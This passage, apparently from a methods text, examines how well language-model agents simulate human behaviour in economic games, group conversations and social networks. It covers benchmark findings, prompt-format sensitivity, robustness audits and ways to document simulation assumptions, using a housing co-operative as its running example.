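The option to punish is the most relevant part of SILICA for the housing co-operative. After each round, a player can give up 1 point to take 3 points away from another player. In human experiments, this option raises contributions. In SILICA, it lowered final-round contributions in four of the nine models for which Bin Tareaf could make the comparison. The largest fall was 53 per cent of the endowment, or nearly 11 of the 20 points. A researcher who used one of these four models might advise the co-operative against fines that would raise contributions.

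Agents based on some of the models had little room to contribute more. Gemma 2's agents, for example, gave almost everything without punishment, so the option to punish could hardly raise their contributions, but this does not explain why it would lower them.

In the median model, agents bought punishment in 97 per cent of runs. Contributions tended to fall furthest in the models whose agents spent the most on it, with a rank correlation of −0.84. Agents running on Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 14B never bought any, and their contributions did not change. Bin Tareaf concludes that the agents react to being punished in the opposite way to people. The correlation alone cannot establish this, because agents may also punish more when others give less. A researcher could separate the two explanations by having the program punish agents at random and observing how their contributions change.

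### An offer of 37 points

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split 100 points and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder rejects it, both normally receive nothing. People often turn down offers below about a third, although accepting would earn them more. A model that rejects low offers might be responding to the situation or reproducing descriptions of human behaviour from its training data.

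To test whether agents respond to the payoffs or recall how people usually play, Bin Tareaf changed the game so that a responder receives 40 points for rejecting an offer. An agent that follows the payoffs should reject any offer below 40, while one that repeats the usual human pattern will still accept offers above about a third of the total.

| Offer | Agent that follows the payoffs | Agent that repeats the human pattern |
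| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 points | Rejects | Rejects |
| 37 points | Rejects | Accepts |
| 45 points | Accepts | Accepts |

Only offers between about a third and 40 can distinguish the two. In the original design, the same model made the offers and answered them, and seven of nine models never made an offer in that range. Bin Tareaf therefore had the program make a fixed series of offers, from 10 to 50 points, under both the old and the new payoffs.

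| What happened to the acceptance threshold under the new payoffs | Models |
| --- | --- |
| It was where the payoffs require | 1 |
| It moved part of the way | 2 |
| It moved in the wrong direction | 2 |
| It did not move | 3 |
| The model had no clear threshold | 3 |
| A threshold appeared for the first time, at the usual human value | 1 |

Only R1-Distill responded correctly to the new payoffs, under which rejecting an offer earned 40 points. It rejected offers of 10 to 37 points in more than 95 per cent of games and accepted offers of 40 or more. It was also the only one of the twelve models trained to reason at length before answering. Qwen3 32B showed no threshold in the ordinary game. Under the new payoffs, it rejected offers up to 30 but accepted offers of 33 and 37, earning 7 and 3 points less than if it had rejected them. Qwen3 8B accepted every offer under both payoffs, including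 offers of 10 points when rejecting would have earned it 40.

SILICA has no human results for the altered game, so the test can show which models follow the payoffs but not which behave like people. If the proposer still gets nothing after a rejection, a considerate person might accept 37 points so that the other player could keep 63. Kindness is a less convincing reason to accept 10, and it cannot explain why a threshold would fall when rejection becomes more attractive. R1-Distill also differed from people in its own offers, which averaged 20 per cent of the pot, half the human figure.

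An altered prisoner's dilemma gives clearer evidence of recall. Bin Tareaf changed the payoffs so that cooperating was the best choice whatever the other player did. Qwen3 32B cooperated in all of the first nine rounds but defected in 32 per cent of final rounds. People often defect in the last round of the ordinary game because nobody can retaliate afterwards. Defecting gains nothing in the altered game, so the model seems to have reproduced the last-round pattern from the ordinary one.

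Bin Tareaf also asked the models, outside the games, whether they recognised each experiment. Their answers did not predict how they played.

### How agents agree on a name

The naming game has been the subject of a public dispute about recall. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) repeatedly paired 24 agents at random and asked each to choose one of ten letters. Both agents gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. The prompt listed the agent's last five encounters but did not mention a wider group. With all four models tested, the whole group came to use the same letter. The researchers studied AI agents for their own sake and did not present them as stand-ins for people, though they compared the results with human experiments.

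They also found that a group can have a preference that its members lack. When the only choices were Q and M, Llama 3.1 70B agents with no memory chose M 50.8 per cent of the time, which was not significantly different from half. By the third encounter, they chose it 56.3 per cent of the time, because agents treated the two letters differently once they had some experience. An agent that had played M and met Q, then played Q and met M, returned to M 84.8 per cent of the time. With the letters swapped, it returned to Q only 45.1 per cent of the time. Testing agents one at a time without any memory would not have revealed this bias.

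Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, doubt that such agreement is spontaneous. They note that after a successful match, the program cuts an agent's list of names to the matched one, which makes further matches on that name more likely. Their main objection is that the game's outcome may already be in the models' training data. They showed the rules to 14 models, ten times each, and asked what the set-up resembled. Most models identified a coordination game and gave repeating a successful choice as the best move. Many also predicted that the players would settle on a single choice. Barrie and Törnberg conclude that the results would look the same whether the agents were forming a convention or just reproducing published findings.

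In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) responded that the rule for updating the list is a standard part of the naming game, and that the result to explain is how pairs that agree on different names end up with the same one. When they asked the models how many people were playing, the models always answered two. An agent that believes it has only one partner should stick to the first name that works, so different pairs would stick to different names and the group would never agree. Committed minorities also changed an established name, which should not happen if agents only repeat a successful choice.

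The figures for Llama 3.1 support this reply. With two letters to choose from, its agents almost always kept their letter after a match and switched after a mismatch. If they always did this, the group could never reach agreement, because an agent playing Q and one playing M would swap letters whenever they met, and the number of agents playing each letter would stay the same. The agents must therefore be doing something else as their memories fill up, and the advice to repeat a successful choice does not explain what. But knowledge from training may still influence those later choices. Flint Ashery and colleagues concede that recall may be a serious problem in the ultimatum game. In informal tests, most models' responses cited published research as the basis for their choices.

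SILICA's version of the naming game originally showed every agent the same list of names in the same order. Six models reached agreement by the fiftieth interaction, the earliest point at which the benchmark can register it. In the five whose detailed records survive, the agents matched from the first interaction, always on the first name in the list. This at first seemed to favour recall, but when Bin Tareaf shuffled the list separately for each agent, those five models needed 75 to 129 interactions to agree. Of the eight models tested with shuffled lists, seven still reached agreement in every run, while Qwen2.5 7B did so in only two of three runs and took far longer.

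This correction applies only to SILICA, because Flint Ashery and colleagues had shuffled the letters from the start. But it suggests that agents agree so easily partly because copies of the same model tend to choose the same names. When Flint Ashery and colleagues offered their agents the whole alphabet, most chose A immediately and the groups settled on it, without needing to remember an experiment or negotiate much.

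SILICA also includes a classic rule-based version of the game from *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems*. Its agents use as little processing power as possible, and they needed a median of 2,076 interactions to agree. Even with shuffled lists, the language-model groups that agreed were 2 to 28 times faster. Members of a housing co-operative do not all share the same leanings, so a simulation in which one model plays everyone may make agreement on a common practice look too easy. Flint Ashery and colleagues suggest testing groups made up of different models.

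How large a committed minority must be to change a convention also depends heavily on the model. In the human experiment that SILICA uses as its reference, the minority needed to be between 21 and 25 per cent of the group. Flint Ashery and colleagues found values from 2 to 67 per cent, depending on the model and on which letter the group already used. SILICA produced estimates for seven models, two at 20 per cent and five at 30 per cent or more. If such a simulation were used to estimate how many early adopters a campaign needs, the result would reflect the choice of model more than the campaign.

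### Three grades of claim

SILICA assigns grades to individual claims, such as "contributions decline over time", and does not give each model an overall score.

| Grade | What a claim needs |
| --- | --- |
| 1. Exploratory | It holds in at least one model under the basic set-up. |
| 2. Robust | It also keeps its direction in at least 80 per cent of altered set-ups, in at least three model families, and does not reverse when the payoffs change. |
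| 3. Transferable | It also matches the human value within the tolerance, and the transcripts are consistent with the process recorded in people. |

The claim that groups form conventions reached the second grade, no claim reached the third, and the rest remained exploratory. On this evidence, Bin Tareaf accepts using such simulations to suggest hypotheses about how an interaction begins, but not to predict how it develops or how an institution such as punishment will affect it.

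Some of the altered set-ups change the agents' instructions, and others only present the same information differently. Even the second kind affected some models' behaviour. For example, swapping the order of the two actions reduced Qwen3 14B's cooperation by 58 percentage points. A claim therefore needs more than one successful simulation to reach the second grade.

The grades depend on the choices of one author, Bin Tareaf, who did not include them in the plan deposited before the runs. The second grade in particular depends on how one counts model families. The claim about conventions qualified in exactly three families, Qwen3, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2. If Qwen3 and Qwen2.5, which come from the same developer, counted as one family, the claim would drop to the first grade. The measurements do not depend on the grades, and a reader who prefers other requirements can apply them to the published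 data.

The choice of models is a more serious limitation. All twelve were small enough to run on a consumer graphics card, and Bin Tareaf switched off the optional reasoning mode in the Qwen3 models. R1-Distill, the only reasoning model, did not complete all the runs. Its success in the altered ultimatum game suggests that stronger reasoning models might follow payoffs more reliably, but one model is weak evidence. Even if they did, they would not be behaving like people, who reject small but profitable offers in the ordinary version of that game.

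Three of the seven human reference values, including those for punishment and committed minorities, each come from only one experiment. Many replications have found that punishment raises contributions, so the reversal among the agents is a real discrepancy, but the size of the human effect is less certain. Most of the participants were at universities in Europe, North America or Israel, and behaviour in the ultimatum game varies considerably between cultures. SILICA also mostly compares averages, so a group of agents could pass even if its members varied much less than people do.

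### Conversations with too little friction

The agents in these games hardly talk. When agents do hold conversations, they tend to agree with one another far more than people do.

Kamoi, Godbole and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Simulated Conversations in Modeling Inconsistent and Uncollaborative Behaviors*, took 300 excerpts from real business, academic and government meetings and public debates. They gave a model a summary of the conversation so far and the latest 30 turns, and asked it to write the next 30. Another model, o4-mini, rated the real and simulated continuations for collaborativeness from 1 to 10. The human conversations averaged 5.7. The table shows the simulated scores when the models wrote one turn at a time.

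| | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain instructions | 8.6 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| Instructions that list difficult behaviours | 1.3 | 4.5 | 1.4 |
| Trained on human conversations | 5.7 | Not tested | Not tested |

The listed behaviours include interrupting, misunderstanding, going off topic and refusing to accept a settled point. Kamoi and colleagues asked the models to include these behaviours about as often as people had earlier in the conversation, but the models included them far more often. In one simulated academic meeting, participants kept misunderstanding the same point after a professor had corrected them.

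The trained version of GPT-4.1 matched the human score exactly, but its conversations were not much like human ones. They were far too repetitive, with participants taking turns to say little more than "that's right" or "okay". The researchers had to count individual behaviours turn by turn to notice this, because two conversations can be equally collaborative on average for quite different reasons.

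The ratings seem reasonable as a rough measure. On a sample of conversations, o4-mini's collaborativeness scores agreed with those of five human raters about as well as the raters agreed with one another. It was less reliable at counting particular behaviours. For example, it counted 12 interruptions where the human raters counted about 33, and it reported unclear intentions far too often. These errors are too small to change the main result, because the plain simulations scored much higher than the human conversations.

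Bian, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion*, also found that agents in simulated chatrooms, run on eight models, used more positive language than people and fewer words of disagreement or negation. The tone became still more positive when the researchers increased the number of participants from 5 to 32, though they tested this with only one small model, Llama 3.1 8B. The human conversations used for comparison were between pairs of paid strangers, who chatted about set topics or invented characters, so they are a weak guide to how a real group argues.

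A likely cause of the models' positive tone is training on human preferences, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train it to produce more answers like the preferred ones. Bian and colleagues found that the preferred answers were more positive than the rejected ones in two widely used collections of such comparisons. This fits the models' behaviour but does not prove that the training caused it. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek Reasoner, were less positive than the others, and on one of the two sets of human conversations o3's tone did not differ significantly from people's.

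A polite tone would matter less if the agents kept their own opinions. *DEBATE* (Chuang, Tu and colleagues, 2025) examined whether they do, with 2,788 Americans in 697 groups of four. Each group discussed one controversial statement, such as "Euthanasia can be justified." Participants privately rated their agreement from 1 to 6, wrote short posts and chatted with each of the other three in turn, then privately rated their agreement again. The researchers built an agent for each participant from that person's demographic details, initial rating and reasons. In the main test, each agent also started from its participant's first post, and the agents then continued the discussion among themselves.

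The simulated groups therefore began with the same disagreements as the human ones, but their opinions converged more strongly. A researcher could easily mistake this for evidence that discussion overcomes polarisation. In Hegselmann and Krause's opinion model, opinions also converge too strongly when ε is too large, because agents then take account of views that real people would dismiss. A simulated meeting of the housing co-operative could end in agreement about fines even if the real residents would leave as divided as they arrived.

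Chuang and colleagues fine-tuned three small open models on the human discussions, which brought the simulated groups' convergence closer to the human level, including for new participants and new topics. The models still did not change their opinions in quite the way people did. Researchers who study how groups reach agreement can use human discussions of this kind to train agents, and can hold some back to check how much the agents still agree too readily.

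## Independence from wording and design choices

The sixth premise is that the simulation's result does not depend on design details that should make no difference. Whoever builds the housing co-operative's simulation has to make dozens of small decisions, such as whether to write a persona as a paragraph or a list, and whether agents remember five rounds or ten. It is hard to decide which of these should affect the result.

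A representation change gives the model the same information in another form, such as a table in place of a sentence. If a simulated resident pays less because her persona is now a list, nothing in the real co-operative corresponds to that change. Ann has no persona, and there is only one true answer to what she would pay. Call that answer h, and let a and b be the results with the two formats. Whatever h is, the worse of the two results misses it by at least

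|a − b| / 2

so a researcher can tell that at least one version is wrong, and roughly how wrong, without any human data. A small gap may still fall within the tolerance, but no gap of this kind is ever a finding about people.

A design change alters what the agents are told or how the simulation is set up, such as who can talk to whom. People may also respond to such a change. For example, residents who meet every day may pay more than residents who never meet, so a difference between the simulated results may reflect a difference in human behaviour.

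Some design choices, such as temperature, have no human counterpart, though, and sensitivity to them is as damaging as sensitivity to format. Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, used simulated participants to estimate how strongly belief in a just world correlates with racial preference. Among 85 real people, the correlation was 0.26. With GPT-3.5 Turbo and one fixed set of prompts, the estimate was 0.17 at temperature 0, 0.00 at 0.5, 0.24 at 1 and −0.18 at 1.5.

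### One persona in three formats

Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, had two copies of a model play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, with the same payoffs as in SILICA. Both copies received the same persona, a strategic player who wants to maximise its long-term payoff and looks for patterns to exploit. They wrote the persona as two sentences of prose, as four bullet points and as a small table, and ran each version 30 times. GPT-5.2 cooperated 98.2 per cent of the time with the prose persona and 23.0 per cent of the time with the bullet points.

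| Change in cooperation, in percentage points | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek V3.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| From prose to bullet points | −75.2 | −77.7 | −35.7 | −1.3 |
| From prose to table | −1.2 | −14.3 | −36.0 | −7.7 |

The three texts differ slightly. The prose mentions staying competitive at the end of a sentence, while the list and the table make it a separate item. That might explain Gemini's results, since the list and the table had the same effect on it. It can't explain GPT-5.2's results, because the table uses almost the same words as the list, but GPT-5.2's agents cooperated 97 per cent of the time when given the table.

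In SILICA's reference data, people cooperate in 20 to 50 per cent of their choices. A researcher who wrote the persona as a list would have found that GPT-5.2 cooperates at a human rate, and might not have tried other formats.

Testing one agent at a time would not have revealed which format matters. The researchers also had each model play against four simple programs, such as one that always cooperates and one that copies the opponent's last move. The figures for GPT-5.2 show how far the format moved cooperation, in either direction:

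| | Against simple programs (average) | Against another copy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prose or bullet points | 27 points | 75 points |
| Prose or table | 59 points | 1 point |

Interaction nearly tripled the effect of the bullet points and eliminated the effect of the table. One possible reason is that the prompt told agents when their opponent was another model with similar instructions, which may have made cooperation look safer. But that would not explain why the list had the opposite pattern.

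Other changes mattered less. Showing the history of play as a story or as a table, with or without summary statistics, changed GPT-5.2's cooperation by at most 6 points and had no significant effect on the other three models. Describing the moves as cooperating fairly or exploiting the other person raised GPT-5.2's cooperation by 19 points over the standard description. Since cooperation cannot exceed 100 per cent, it was at most 81 per cent under the standard description, but it was 98.2 per cent with the same prose persona in the experiment on formats. The published instructions for the two experiments describe the game in slightly different words, which may explain the difference.

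Most representation changes are probably harmless. In SILICA, Bin Tareaf found significant shifts in only 8 of 71 tests of representation changes, compared with 56 of 111 tests of design changes. But it would have been hard to predict that bullet points would be among the harmful representation changes, or that they would hardly affect DeepSeek.

### Who is connected to whom

The second experiment is about echo chambers, in which people mostly respond to others who share their opinion. A hundred agents with fixed views on the regulation of advanced AI spent 15 rounds on a simulated social network. In each round, about 30 per cent of them became active, saw up to five recent posts from their neighbours, and could post, repost, reply or do nothing. If W is the share of reposts and replies that stay within one opinion group, and E is the share to expect if agents ignored opinions, the strength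 of the echo chamber is

r = (W − E) / (1 − E)

With W at 0.55 and E at 0.40, for example, r is 0.25.

In their first paper, Ye and colleagues ran GPT-5.2 on three networks. Each agent had the same number of neighbours in all three, but like-minded agents were neighbours slightly more often in the second network than in the first, and more often still in the third. r rose from 0.14 to 0.25 to 0.29. Real networks also differ in this way, so the result is a finding about the simulated society and could be checked against real platforms. When supporters of regulation held the best-connected positions, 76 per cent of responses stayed within a group, compared with 69 per cent when opponents held them.

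Doubling the agents' memory from two rounds to four made no significant difference in the first paper. This was also true for GPT-5.2 in the follow-up paper, but the longer memory raised r by 0.06 to 0.09 in the other three models. Two other results differed between the papers even for GPT-5.2. Showing agents ten posts instead of five raised r by 0.03 in the first paper and by 0.001 in the second. Making agents active more often had no significant effect in the first paper but raised r by 0.07 in the second. The different statistical tests used in the two papers don't fully explain these changes, because the estimates changed too. A single report of "no significant difference" from 30 runs is therefore weak evidence that a design choice doesn't affect the results.

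Format mattered in the follow-up too. GPT-5.2's r was 0.19 lower with prose personas than with bullet points, a larger difference than the one between the least and the most clustered networks. The agents chose the same kind of action in 99.7 per cent of matched decisions, but the format changed whom they replied to, so a researcher who checked only the kind of action would have missed the effect. For Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, the format had no significant effect on r.

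### From "knows" to "learns"

It is sometimes unclear whether a new wording carries the same information. In *Prompt Sensitivity of Generative Agents*, Williams and Hosseinichimeh (2026) simulated an epidemic in an imaginary town of 100 people. Each day, they gave a 2023 version of ChatGPT each resident's traits and state of health, along with the share of the town newly infected, and its answer determined whether that resident stayed at home. Anyone who went out met five others and could catch or spread the virus. They changed one part of the set-up at a time and compared how many residents went out at the same level of infection.

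| Change | Residents going out |
| --- | --- |
| Each resident "is aware of" the virus instead of "knows about" it | No detectable change |
| Each resident "learns about" the virus | About 10 percentage points fewer |
| Residents work despite having enough savings, instead of to support themselves | About 9 percentage points more |
| All residents have women's names | No detectable change |
| Everyone is called Jose or Maria | No detectable change |

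The effect of "learns" is easy to defend, because someone who has only just heard of a virus may well be more careful. But it means a single verb can turn a representation change into a design change.

The result for savings surprised Williams and Hosseinichimeh, who had expected people with savings to stay at home. They suspect that the model treated the residents as people who enjoy their work. The new sentence could be read that way, since it states that they go to work even though they don't need the money. It therefore changed both the residents' finances and their apparent attitude to work, which is the confounding that the third premise rules out. A sentence stating only that the resident could afford a month without pay would have been a cleaner test.

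The results that showed no change are reassuring, but they are limited because each version ran five times, the synonym test used one very close pair, and every resident had personality traits that may have mattered more than a name.

### An audit for each claim

Ye and colleagues sort the choices a researcher might vary into a taxonomy called TRAILS (Taxonomy for Robustness Audits In LLM Simulations). It has five kinds of representation change and eight kinds of design change, which they divide between three levels. The examples here are for the co-operative.

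| Level | What can vary | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Representation | Format, order of instructions, wording, presentation of the history, sequence of events | Past payments as sentences or as a table |
| Design: agents | Model, persona, beliefs and reasoning, memory | Residents remember one year of payments or five |
| Design: interaction | Who acts when and sees what, how an intervention arrives | The treasurer announces fines in person or by letter |
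| Design: society | Networks and institutions, number and mix of agents | Twelve residents or sixty |

Some changes are hard to classify. TRAILS lists agents' speaking order under both representation and interaction. It also treats cutting a conversation to its last three turns as a representation change, although this removes information. Ye and colleagues class the moral description of the prisoner's dilemma as a representation change, but one that a claim about cooperation should mention as a condition, because real players would also react to the word "exploit". A simpler test may be whether the people being simulated would ever encounter what changed. For example, players read the rules of a game but never a description of their own persona.

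No study can vary everything, so the researchers propose an audit card that starts from one particular claim. The researcher states the claim and what would have to stay true for it to survive, then lists the changes to test and says which of them ought to matter. Next come the number of runs, the models and the tolerance, all fixed before anyone sees the results. The researcher then reports how much each change mattered, with the uncertainty, and chooses one of four verdicts:

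- Robust: the claim survives every change tested, and the tests were broad and precise enough to challenge it.
- Scope-limited: it holds under only some of the conditions that ought to matter.
- Implementation-sensitive: a choice that ought not to matter substantially changes the conclusion.
- Inconclusive: the tests were too few or too imprecise.

Suppose the co-operative's claim is that the option to fine one another raises residents' contributions in the tenth round by at least 2 of their 20 points. An audit might produce these invented results:

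| Version | Ought it to matter? | Rise in contributions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original: prose personas, groups of four, fines of 3 points | – | 4.1 |
| Personas as lists | No | 3.7 |
| Payment history as a table | No | 3.2 |
| Lower temperature | No | 3.9 |
| Groups of twelve | Yes | 2.6 |
| Fines of 1 point | Yes | 0.6 |

If the estimates are precise enough, the verdict is "scope-limited". In this model, fines work when they are large, so the co-operative now knows to watch the size of the fine. If the lists had cut the rise to 0.5 points, the verdict would have been "implementation-sensitive", even if the researchers preferred the prose version. If the simulation had run only five times, and the rise with lists could therefore have been anywhere from −1 to 8 points, the audit would have been inconclusive.

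The two papers by Ye and colleagues show why the criterion has to be fixed first. In the earlier paper, they call the presence of an echo chamber scope-limited, because the share of responses within a group was below half in the least clustered network (46 per cent) and above half in the next (54 per cent). But half is a natural threshold only for two groups of equal size. The agents in that paper fell into three groups, and r was above zero even in the least clustered network. In the follow-up, Ye and colleagues call the claim inconclusive, because nobody had fixed a criterion for an echo chamber.

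How thorough the audit must be depends on the claim. For exploratory work, Ye and colleagues ask researchers to check that the result doesn't depend on a single prompt, run or model. An explanation has to hold under reasonable alternatives for the personas, memory, interaction and environment. A forecast of a policy's effects needs the broadest and most precise audit, particularly where public health or financial markets are at stake. Open-ended simulations need more testing than games with fixed payoffs because they involve more choices. The co-operative could put fines on the agenda of its next meeting after trying two prompts and two models, but it should not base a repair budget on those tests alone.

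### Repeatability and accuracy

A simulation can survive every change in an audit and still be wrong about people. Suppose real residents contribute 10 points on average, while the simulated average is 14 with a standard deviation of 1 between runs. The expected squared error of one run is

(14 − 10)² + 1² = 17

which corresponds to a typical error of 4.1 points. Averaging 30 runs reduces the second term to 1/30, and the typical error is still 4.0 points. More runs make the answer more repeatable without bringing it any closer to the human one.

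*Consistently Wrong* (2026), on the blog CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, describes how Steffen Jahn and colleagues measured both properties. They ran a 123-variable survey about plant-based alternatives to meat on three samples of people, one a week, and generated 21 simulated datasets with ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini. They then checked how consistently the human and simulated samples each reproduced their own results from week to week.

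| Sample | Self-consistency |
| --- | --- |
| Simulated, all respondents generated in a batch from one prompt | 0.59 |
| Simulated, respondents built up one after another | 0.75 |
| Simulated, from a varied set of personas created first | 0.86 |
| People | 0.87 |

The best method was thus almost exactly as repeatable as a human survey, but average agreement with the human samples stayed below 0.50 in nearly all the simulated conditions. The methods that greatly improved repeatability improved agreement far less. A company that ran the survey twice with simulated respondents and got the same answer both times could easily mistake that for evidence that real people would answer the same way.

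Demographic details and broad preferences were fairly repeatable in the simulated samples, but views of particular products were much less so, as were relationships between variables. Accuracy also varies with the target. Simulation was more successful for the rankings of personal-care products that Suchecki and Florès describe.

### Objections to audits

All empirical methods are sensitive to something. Human surveys depend on who answers them, and hand-written agent-based models depend on their starting conditions. Ye and colleagues accept this, but they answer the objection that simulations are being unfairly singled out by arguing that other fields have built routines for dealing with this sensitivity. One is the specification curve, which plots a result under many defensible combinations of choices so that readers can see how typical the published result is.

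Cummins drew such a curve for part of the research by Argyle and colleagues, which compared how strongly voters' characteristics and opinions are associated in real and simulated data. The original simulation matched the human pattern with a correlation of 0.72. Cummins tried 66 combinations of model, temperature, prompt style and background information on 500 of the voters. The 53 combinations that produced enough usable answers had correlations from 0.23 to 0.84, with a median of 0.58. The original result was better than most of these, and a researcher who made other reasonable choices could have concluded that the method works much less well.

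The same paper offers some support for the objection. When Cummins split the 85 people from the study of just-world beliefs into random halves, the correlation in one half typically missed the correlation in the other by 0.24. The simulated samples typically missed by 0.26, only slightly more. But human sampling error shrinks as more people take part, whereas adding agents does not help determine which temperature is right.

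A researcher also cannot simply pick the best configuration and keep it. Among the 85 people, the configuration that came closest in one half of the sample was off by 0.003 there and by 0.381 in the other half. Among the 500 voters, the best configuration was much more consistent, scoring 0.88 in one half and 0.80 in the other. Tuning a simulation to human data therefore requires a lot of human data.

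Another objection is that people also respond to wording, as they did in the problem about the disease, so agents that ignored every rewording would be unrealistic. This is true for any text that people also read. For such text, researchers can give both wordings to people and require the agents to shift by a similar amount. Models can fail that test by reacting too little. Cummins cites an experiment by Schröder and colleagues, who reworded moral scenarios so that they looked much the same but meant something different. People changed their judgements, while the models gave nearly identical ratings to both versions. The objection doesn't apply to the 75-point difference in the prisoner's dilemma, because no human player reads a persona in bullet points.

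The most practical objection to testing every combination of design choices is the cost. TRAILS has 13 dimensions. With just two options for each, there are 2¹³ = 8,192 combinations, and running each one 30 times would take 245,760 runs. At about $2 a run, the price of the epidemic simulation in June 2023, this would cost nearly half a million dollars. Changing one dimension at a time needs only 14 versions and 420 runs, or $840, but it misses problems that appear only when two choices combine. A random sample of the combinations would catch some of those problems for a similar sum.

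Ye and colleagues ask for less than the full audit. They advise researchers to start with the choices most likely to produce the claimed effect by themselves, and to try several alternatives for each. They also recommend using more than one family of models before writing about "LLM agents" in general, and listing whatever remains untested so that the next team knows where to begin.

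## Ways to write the assumptions down

When a researcher writes an agent's rule by hand, nothing outside the code affects what the agent does. But a language model playing a resident of the housing co-operative draws on billions of weights, which are numbers set in training that nobody can read as rules. In *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations*, Fan, Murugan and colleagues (2026) raise the objection that developers document their training text poorly, so nobody knows whose assumptions a model has absorbed, and that the same visible behaviour can come from quite different internal processes. A complete list of a simulation's assumptions therefore seems impossible.

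Writing down every assumption in a language model is probably impossible. But Ma points out in *Can Machines Think Like Humans?* that nobody can fully trace how a person reaches a decision either, and social scientists have still found general patterns in what people do. A researcher needs to state only the assumptions on which a given conclusion depends. The co-operative's forecast about fines depends on how residents react to one another's payments, and hardly at all on what the model has learned about medieval history.

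This reply is limited because researchers don't always know what their conclusion depends on. Before Lin and colleagues looked, few people would have thought to write down that a technical health coach must not turn the simulated user into an athlete. Researchers can therefore add to the list whenever a test reveals a new assumption.

One assumption that clearly belongs on the co-operative's list is that people contribute to a common fund only if others do. In a form that can fail, it might read:

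> Simulated residents who learn that the others gave an average of 4 of their 20 points last month will give an average of 2 to 6 points this month. If the others gave an average of 10, they will give 8 to 12, and if the others gave 16, they will give 14 to 18. An average outside its range counts as failure.

These ranges describe near-perfect matching, and a real study would take its ranges from human results. There are at least four ways to build such an assumption into a simulation or record that it is there.

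### A standard description

Researchers who write agent-based models by hand have had a common format for describing them since 2006, called ODD (Overview, Design concepts, Details). *VISA* (2026), which proposes a stricter format, lists ODD's seven elements: the model's purpose, its variables and scales, the order of events, the design concepts, the starting state, the input data and the submodels. The rules for behaviour go in the submodels, which for Schelling's board would state when a counter moves and where it goes. A later extension, ODD+D, adds questions about human decision-making.

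The format doesn't fit language models well. *YuLan-OneSim* (2025) presents a program that interviews a user, writes an ODD description and builds a simulation from it. Downes, Milletich and Hirst (2026), in *ODD+LLM*, note that these descriptions omit which language model runs, how the program assembles the prompt and how it turns a reply into an action. They propose five additional blocks:

- the agent's memory and possible actions
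- the exact text of the persona
- the model version and its settings
- every request to the model, from the information that goes in to the action that comes out
- the checks against human or other data

For the co-operative, the fourth block would record whether residents see each neighbour's payment or only the average, and how many months they see. It would also record what happens when the program can't read a reply. Suppose all four residents pay 10 points, but the program enters one garbled answer as zero. The other three see an average of 6.7 instead of 10, and residents who match their neighbours will cut their payments because of the program's error.

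Published papers rarely contain this much detail. Downes and colleagues examined 28 simulations and found that none of the papers would let another researcher rebuild the main request to the model without guessing. On the items about building prompts and reading replies, 77 per cent of the entries were incomplete, though only one person did the scoring.

Downes and colleagues also rebuilt the naming game of Flint Ashery and colleagues with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The original prompt has the model predict a player's choice as an outside observer. With that prompt, 7 of 20 groups settled on the letter M. When the prompt instead addressed the model as the player, all 20 groups settled on M, about three times as fast. Someone rebuilding the game from memory could easily write the second version. Five other choices made no detectable difference, but 20 runs are only enough to detect large effects.

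A full description makes a simulation easier to repeat and gives researchers something to vary when they complete an audit card. Downes and colleagues have yet to test whether such a description helps people rebuild simulations correctly. Even a perfect description would not state how a language model will behave, because the model's entry records only what the researcher asked it. In Schelling's model, by contrast, the submodel specifies what a counter will do.

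### Rules and beliefs outside the language model

A researcher can also write part of the behaviour as a fixed rule instead of leaving it to the language model. In the simulated market for AI benchmarks that Dave and colleagues built, each AI company has a belief about how much weight a benchmark gives to abilities such as coding or safety, but can't see the true weights. After each round, a fixed rule compares the company's predicted score with its actual score and adjusts the belief, with a learning rate between 0.10 and 0.20. The language model chooses only how to divide the budget between research, safety and the product. The researchers can also replace the language model with simple rules, and any pattern that still appears can't depend on the language model's choices.

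The co-operative could treat trust in the same way. Let b be what a resident expects the others to pay and m what they actually paid. The program then computes

new b = b + λ × (m − b)

where λ is the speed of learning. If a resident expected 10 points, the others paid 5 and λ is 0.2, the new expectation is 9. The program puts this number into the prompt, and the language model decides what to pay. Anyone who thinks that residents lose trust faster can raise λ and run the simulation again.

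The researcher can't see how the model uses an expectation of 9 points, but can measure the effect by supplying every expectation from 0 to 20 and recording the payments. Stating the belief may not be enough in a strategic game, where the models Kong and colleagues tested also needed guidance on how to reason about other players. Stronger reasoning models needed less guidance but still needed an exact description of the task.

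If the program also calculates the payment, the assumption holds by construction. The language model can then write the residents' letters and speeches, but the researcher can no longer learn anything from it about how much the residents pay.

### Prompts built from a theory

In *General Social Agents*, Manning and Horton (2025) let the language model make the decision but write a theory of human behaviour into its instructions. They choose among candidate instructions by how well the model's decisions match human data from one game, then test the chosen instructions on different games.

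In the 11–20 game, each player requests an amount from 11 to 20 and keeps it, and undercutting the other player by exactly one earns 20 more. According to level-k theory, people differ in how many steps ahead they think. A level-0 player takes the safe 20, a level-1 player expects this and asks for 19, a level-2 player asks for 18, and so on. Among the 108 students who played the original game, 32 per cent asked for 17 and 30 per cent for 18. Given only the rules, GPT-4o asked for 19 in 87 per cent of cases.

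Manning and Horton wrote ten prompts, most of them describing a mixture of levels, such as "You vary between a 1, 2, and 3-level thinker." Each prompt θ produces its own distribution of requests, P_θ. They then looked for weights w_θ, none negative and adding up to 1, that bring the mixture

sum over all prompts θ of w_θ × P_θ

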